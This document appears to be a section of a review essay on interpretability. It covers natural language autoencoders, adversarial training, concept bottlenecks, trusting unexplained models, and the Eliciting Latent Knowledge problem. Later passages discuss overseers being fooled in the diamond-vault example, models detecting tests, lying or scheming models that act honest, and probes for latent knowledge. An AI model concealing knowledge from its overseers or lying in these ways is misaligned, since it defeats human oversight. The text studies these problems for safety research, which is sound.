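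Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still misdescribe it. A courier can find the right address from "the house with the blue door" without learning who lives there. They accept that editing a description can show that an activation affects the output, but argue that this doesn't settle what the activation represents. For example, a description might attribute to Claude a belief that it is being tested when the activation only represents that the prompt looks artificial. Making the prompts more realistic would reduce both the belief and the appearance of artificiality, so it wouldn't show which one the activation represents.

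This objection seems right about the training score, and the errors in the descriptions support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. Readers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was computing, which is usually what they want to know.

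In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another model to reward true claims in the descriptions and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague and full of hedges. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training on reconstruction could make descriptions less useful. For example, clues to when a book was written became rarer while the reconstruction score kept improving, perhaps because those clues did little to help rebuild the activation.

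Their most relevant result is that descriptions of a model's activations revealed information that was missing from the model's answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text.

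Those signals could be put into words, however. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The method seems better suited to information that ordinary language can express than to machine-only concepts, because training keeps the verbaliser close to the style of ordinary summaries. The verbaliser has to express an unfamiliar concept in the nearest familiar words or leave it out. The 20% to 40% of the variance that the descriptions miss could include such concepts, but it could also be noise or detail that didn't fit.

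### Explanations that lead to discoveries

Scientists can test an explanation independently of the model by checking whether it predicts the result of a new experiment. Some systems are designed to make this easy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes. Adam's hypotheses were written in logic, so biologists could read them without having to extract them from a network, and it ran laboratory experiments to choose between them.

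An antibiotic study by Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2023, started from neural networks instead. The researchers measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells, trained networks on the results, and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. They then searched the promising molecules for the fragments responsible for their scores. When they tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* were concentrated in groups that shared such fragments. One group was effective against drug-resistant strains and reduced infections in mice.

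This is much stronger evidence than a persuasive description, because the bacteria would have survived if the fragments had been irrelevant. The explanation was also easy to pass on, since chemists can draw a molecular fragment and look for it in other compounds. They learned a new fact about a kind of object they already understood. Discoveries like this may be typical of those people can use soonest, but they are weak evidence about whether people can learn concepts that need a new vocabulary.

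### How much could people learn?

Large models may use so many concepts that teaching them all would take a long time. If 10,000 of the directions found by a sparse autoencoder were real concepts and each took 15 minutes to learn, about as long as the doctors' training on retinas, a person would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time study. The next model might use different concepts. Teams could divide the work, but they would still need to choose which concepts matter, perhaps by measuring how much each one affects the decisions they care about.

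The successes so far, including the grandmasters', don't show what share of a machine's concepts people could learn, because researchers didn't pick the concepts at random. The first new words, for example, stood mostly for things like length and flattery. Researchers could estimate the share more fairly by drawing concepts at random from those that strongly affect a model's answers, teaching each to a group of people, and testing them and an untaught group on new cases. Failures would be as informative as successes, particularly if experts with more time and better teaching failed to learn the same concepts.

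## What can be done when a feature resists explanation?

Even with better teaching and translation, people may fail to explain some of the features a model uses, and they still have to decide whether to use the model. They can train it to rely less on features people can't perceive or name, or they can leave those features in place and look for other reasons to trust it.

### Training against invisible changes

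Ilyas and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a model will be both robust and interpretable only if engineers build human assumptions into its training. The most common way to do this is adversarial training, which solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and δ is a change to the image x that stays within a fixed limit. For each training image, a program looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, usually by taking a few small steps in the direction that raises it fastest. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

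The human assumption lies in the limit on δ. If engineers permit only changes that people wouldn't notice, a network can't keep its loss low by relying on patterns that such changes reverse. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the design of convolutional networks, which builds in the assumption that moving an object within a picture doesn't change what it is.

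Tsipras and colleagues use a toy dataset with one visible feature and many faint ones. They prove that adversarial training on this dataset makes a simple classifier rely on the visible feature, and that the classifier is then 95% accurate with or without an attack.

In real networks, people can see some of the difference between ordinary training and adversarial training, which makes networks more robust. Tsipras and colleagues made saliency maps showing how much a small change to each pixel would affect a network's loss. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted one photograph until a network's last layer before the output responded to it almost as it did to a second photograph. The result often still looked like the first photograph when the network was ordinary, but came to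 resemble the second when it was robust, even if the second showed a kind of object the network had never trained on. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports similar benefits for robust versions of CLIP.

Attackers can use these clearer signals too. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of a face. This helps attackers trying to reconstruct the faces in the training data.

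### Do robust networks see as people do?

A network can produce recognisable pictures and still separate categories differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed. For example, one favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while each network's choice predicted it 49% to 51% of the time.

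On each of these pictures, exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given person, so the four scores were bound to average about 50%. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. A second comparison avoided this constraint by using seventeen other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better were not noticeably closer to people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only on images very close to real photographs.

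Robustness does bring networks closer to people on another measure. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of all images that a network would accept as, for example, "a photo of a bedroom". For CLIP, images sampled from this set look like noise to a person. The set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks, which leaves less room for such images.

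### The cost in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The last column of the table covers only the networks for which Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust networks | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost compared with the same design |
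|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30 networks) |

For some designs, Bunzel used the accuracy from an older training recipe, so the real loss of accuracy could be larger. But the newest network in the benchmark dates from 2024, and methods are improving. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) reports a method that achieves top robustness with nearly the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and parts of ImageNet.

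The accuracy lost through adversarial training doesn't directly measure how much hidden signal a network has stopped using, because adversarial training is also a harder task. With few training examples, it can even raise accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it did so on a small set of handwritten digits but lowered accuracy once the set was large.

### Predicting only through named concepts

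Engineers can also force a network to base its answer on concepts that people have chosen. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two stages. The first turns an image into a score for each concept, such as "black wings", and the second predicts the answer from those scores alone. If the first stage mistakes a smudge on an X-ray for a bone spur, a doctor can correct the score and see how the prediction changes.

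Koh and colleagues tried this on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. The most accurate version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. They also predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, using ten features that radiologists assess. The concept model did slightly better than the ordinary one on the X-rays, perhaps because radiologists use the same features to decide the grade.

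But the scores can contain more than the concepts. Suppose the first stage scores "black wings" at 0.91 for every crow and 0.94 for every raven. A person would read both as "yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the birds apart, and the difference might come from a faint pattern that isn't on the list. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

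I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

This means that the network's representation of a concept, Ĉ, contains more information about the answer Y than the concept's true value C does.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it using the concepts least related to the answer. One simple classifier predicts the answer from the network's scores for those concepts, and another predicts it from their true values. If the first is much more accurate, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

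A low leakage measurement can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one of four kinds of concept model, but that kind predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can use other information in the image without any of it leaking through the concepts.

A common remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. This often lowers accuracy because it discards information in the exact scores (Park, 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*). With a good list of concepts, the loss can be small. In Park's tests on birds, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 67.3%. A yes-or-no model that also learned which concepts tend to occur together reached 72.4%.

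The loss of accuracy is much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models with only 22 bird concepts. A model that learned to use only these concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this leakage, the use of information outside the named concepts, can be harmless. People can still improve the model's predictions by correcting its concepts if its training includes making predictions from the correct concept values. For each species, the leaky and restricted models shared about 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units.

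The overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unnamed units seem to account for most of the 26-point gain, so they must often determine the answer. The named concepts can't explain those cases. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial. The paper also sets aside the concern that leaked information may be a shortcut, on the grounds that shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

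When the unnamed information has its own units, researchers can at least switch those units off to see how much the model depends on them. They may also be able to name some of what has leaked. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, trained a model with broad labels such as "contains vegetables", then used sparse autoencoders to find narrower concepts, such as onions and carrots, in the numbers that represented the broad concept. These are familiar concepts that nobody had labelled, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a concept that people lack.

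### Learning what people find similar

Another approach trains networks on people's judgements of similarity. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues started from a public dataset in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects millions of times.

The collection covers too few images to retrain a large vision model directly, so the researchers used it to train a small addition to an existing model. They used the combined model to rate similarities among many more photographs, then trained other vision models to match those ratings. The retrained models matched human judgements more closely and did better on other tasks, such as learning a new category from a few examples.

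So a human assumption can improve a model's performance as well as limit it. But this method restricts a network less than the others. A faint pattern in the pixels rarely affects which of three objects seems out of place, so a network could match people's answers and still use such a pattern to classify images.

### Losing real signals along with shortcuts

Adversarial training and concept lists exclude features that people can't perceive or haven't named, whether or not those features are real signals. In the study of knee pain, the network's scores partly reflected something other than the features radiologists usually measure. If this included a new sign of damage, a model limited to the usual features would have missed it. Adversarial training also wouldn't stop a network from using chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, because the tubes are easy to see.

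Accuracy on the original dataset doesn't show whether a restriction has removed features that are useful elsewhere. Suppose an ordinary network scores 90% at the hospital where it trained, and a restricted one scores 82%. If they score 89% and 82% at other hospitals, the hidden features were useful there too, and removing them means more wrong diagnoses. If the ordinary network falls to 75% at other hospitals while the restricted one stays at 82%, the restriction has helped. To find out, researchers have to test the unrestricted network at other hospitals too, even though they can't explain it.

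### Trusting a tool before understanding it

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They still don't know exactly how lithium treats bipolar disorder. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often relies on treatments like these, and that evidence of an AI system's accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation of how it works.

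This is a good argument against rejecting every unexplained model. But while aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, a network's input can change whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or updates its software. A clinical trial supports using the network under the trial's conditions. If nobody knows which feature the network uses, nobody can predict which changes would make it fail, so hospitals would have to keep checking its answers, for example against later biopsies.

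Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. That limit applies only to cases from the same source. Even then, a hospital that handles a million scans could see up to 1,000 errors.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that the importance of understanding a network depends on whether scientists use its output to suggest a hypothesis or as evidence that the hypothesis is true. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a mathematical knot from several others. Its success suggested an unexpected connection between the properties. The mathematicians checked which inputs mattered most, guessed a formula and eventually proved a theorem, with a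 proof that doesn't depend on the network.

The antibiotic study is similar, because the researchers tested the compounds on bacteria. But when a hospital uses a hidden feature to diagnose patients, the doctor may have no other evidence for choosing a treatment, so the network has to be reliable.

### Why proofs are different

Mathematicians can accept a result even if nobody has followed the reasoning. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step obeys a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether a person or a neural network suggested the steps.

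In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that, after years of work, the referees said they were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in a form that a computer could check completely, and finished in 2014. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of a theorem means what they intended, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

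Nobody has a checker like this for the claim that a faint texture indicates pneumonia, because the claim is about patients and scanners, including future ones, and no set of rules can settle it from existing data. A computer can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular X-ray would alter a network's answer, but not that the answer is right.

### What a model knows and what people believe

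If an AI system has information that the people overseeing it lack, they may be unable to check its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that controls a vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system may need to represent the theft in its activations, even though people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

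Engineers could train a second network, called a reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would have to train it on cases where people can work out the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in those cases: one that translates what the system represents about the diamond, and one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people can't supply the right label.

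Christiano and colleagues considered many ways of favouring the translator, such as preferring a simpler or faster reporter, and for each one they described a possible situation in which it would fail. Preferring a simpler reporter could fail if the system represents the world in a very unfamiliar way, because translating its knowledge could then be more complicated than predicting what a person would say.

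Methods for reading activations face the same difficulty. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers people already know. Researchers can't write such questions about a feature nobody has noticed, so they have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to it.

Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a simple version of this hope in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still find the right answer in the activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers to all the questions. Knowledge that a model has and people lack might take a form that is harder for a probe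 to find.

### Looking for a few important properties

Overseers may only need to detect a few properties, such as whether a model is lying or has realised that it is in a test, rather than have a reporter that can answer every question. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift towards narrower goals like these, working on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

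Nanda, Engels and colleagues suggest measuring progress on a proxy task, one that resembles the real problem and that researchers can score today. They also advise starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and developing new ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than complex methods. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this programme.

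The narrower aim suits models with hidden features, because a detector for lies can be useful even if most of the model's other features remain unexplained. But a good detector can raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a probe detects 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 lies and about 10,000 honest answers, and overseers would need another way to tell them apart.

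Critics object to judging interpretability by its results on proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges that slow research with unpredictable benefits is hard to justify when safety problems seem urgent, but calls the pragmatic approach "quietly broken". One concern is that a method may succeed on a proxy task by using a shortcut. If researchers test a lie detector on models that they have told to lie, the detector may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. It would then score well on the proxy task but miss a model that lies without being told to.

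A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objects that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have said in advance what a theory of mechanics would be good for. This is a reason for some people to keep doing basic research, but it doesn't show that understanding whole networks will be one of those breakthroughs.

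Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more specific defence of the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that understanding a model's mechanism is especially valuable when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, such as when a scheming model acts like an honest one. The two reporters in the vault example pose the same problem, because they give identical answers wherever people can check.

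Researchers could partly address this problem by creating cases where they know the truth but the people labelling the reporter's answers do not. For example, they could stage a theft in a simulated vault and show the labellers only the video. A reporter that still answered correctly would have passed a meaningful test. However, the researchers would understand the theft, so the test would provide less evidence about features that nobody understands.
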